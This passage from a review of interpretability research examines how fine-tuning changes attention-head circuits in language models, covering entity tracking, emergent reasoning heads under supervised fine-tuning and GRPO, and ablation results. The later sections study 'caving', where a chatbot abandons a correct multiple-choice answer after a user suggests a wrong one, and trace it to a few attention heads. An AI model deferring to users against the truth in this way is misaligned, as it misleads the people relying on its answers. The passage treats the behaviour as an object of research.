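| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights trainable | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less. The same heads therefore still worked after fine-tuning, and they worked better in the arithmetic models. The heads also follow the same procedure in all four models. They first locate the box in the list and then retrieve the object from that position. Copying this circuit's activations from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B improved Llama-7B's performance, so the two models must represent the information in compatible ways.

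However, the original heads account for only 7 of the 16 percentage points that Goat-7B gained. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. Their paper's title fairly describes what happened to the procedure, but the set of heads that carries it out more than doubled.

### Heads that emerge in reasoning models

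Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, argue that training a model to reason at length creates new specialised attention heads. Working mainly with Qwen models, they identified a circuit for mathematics problems before and after training, and counted a head as emergent if it appeared only in the later circuit.

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions produced many new heads, about half of them within 100 steps, and most lasted until the end of training. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's answers to the same question, heads appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell, and few remained at the end. Park and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning adds lasting components, while GRPO searches for a small number of useful changes. The difference was less clear in a small Llama model, where GRPO also activated many heads.

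Ablation gives mixed support to the claim that these heads do the reasoning. The table shows scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, before and after the researchers disabled about five to ten emergent heads in two models trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 30.0 → 26.6 | 26.6 → 16.6 |
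| 7 billion parameters | 40.0 → 53.3 | 43.3 → 46.6 |

Each year's competition has 30 questions, so one question is worth about 3.3 points. With the heads disabled, the smaller model answered one fewer question correctly on the first set and three fewer on the second. The larger model answered four more correctly on the first set and one more on the second, whereas its scores should have fallen if the disabled heads were essential to its reasoning. In a separate model that the researchers fine-tuned, ablating about ten emergent heads reduced most scores nearly to zero, so some of these heads do matter there. But heads can be essential without being specific to reasoning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, disabling heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced every score to zero.

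Park and colleagues' method for finding the circuits also makes them harder to compare. For each model, the normal prompt used that model's typical style of opening, and the corrupted prompt used the other model's. The original model typically opens with phrases such as "To determine", and the reasoning model with phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the emergent heads may therefore reflect how an answer begins rather than how the model solves the problem.

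Other studies also find that the effect on circuits depends on the training method. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that GRPO and the related method PPO made the flow of information more redundant and more flexible. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, had weaker or inconsistent effects. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning preserves existing circuits better than supervised fine-tuning does. Better preservation would fit the small number of lasting changes that Park and colleagues saw under GRPO in Qwen. More redundant information flow suggests a broader effect, so the changes from reinforcement learning are probably not always small.

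### New circuit or new trigger

A head that training has already built can be missing from a circuit if the prompt doesn't bring it into use. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Many Biases, One Circuit* for a common failing of chatbots. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to a wrong option if the user adds "I think the answer is B". They call this caving, and researchers often blame it on the training that turns a model into an assistant.

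In three of the five models tested, resetting eight attention heads to their values without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of the answer switches. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The same few heads were largely responsible for the switches under four kinds of hint, including irrelevant facts about a wrong option.

Most base models, which have had no assistant training, also caved when the researchers presented the questions as plain text. In chat format, these models rarely answered correctly, so they had few right answers to abandon. Chat-format results therefore overstate how much assistant training contributes to caving. In plain text, four of the six base models caved significantly more than their fine-tuned versions did.

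Gupta and colleagues found that very little training brought the behaviour into chat format. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B caved at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Even with no training, and so no change to the weights, putting eight turns of unrelated dialogue before the question raised caving from 22% to 69% on one set of questions. On a larger set, resetting six of the heads undid about half of the switches that the dialogue caused.

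Hints then had a greater effect after the final reinforcement-learning stage than after DPO in 12 of 13 tests. For two pairs of models, the researchers made each checkpoint use the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Swapping the patterns in six random layers, excluding those already known to be involved, moved it much less.

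This is stronger evidence about a circuit's origin than comparing two lists of heads, because the researchers tested the base model in a format it could handle and intervened on what later training had changed. They also copied the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into fine-tuned models, which barely affected caving. The difference in caving between the models must therefore come mostly from other weights, including those that determine the input to these heads.

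Gupta and colleagues claim only that post-training did not build the circuit they identified. Their main tests use multiple-choice questions, and some results missed criteria they had set in advance. Solving hard mathematics problems may require mechanisms that caving does not, so Park and colleagues could still be right about new reasoning heads. Researchers could test this by giving the base model prompts that contain the start of a long worked solution and checking whether the supposedly new heads are active there too.
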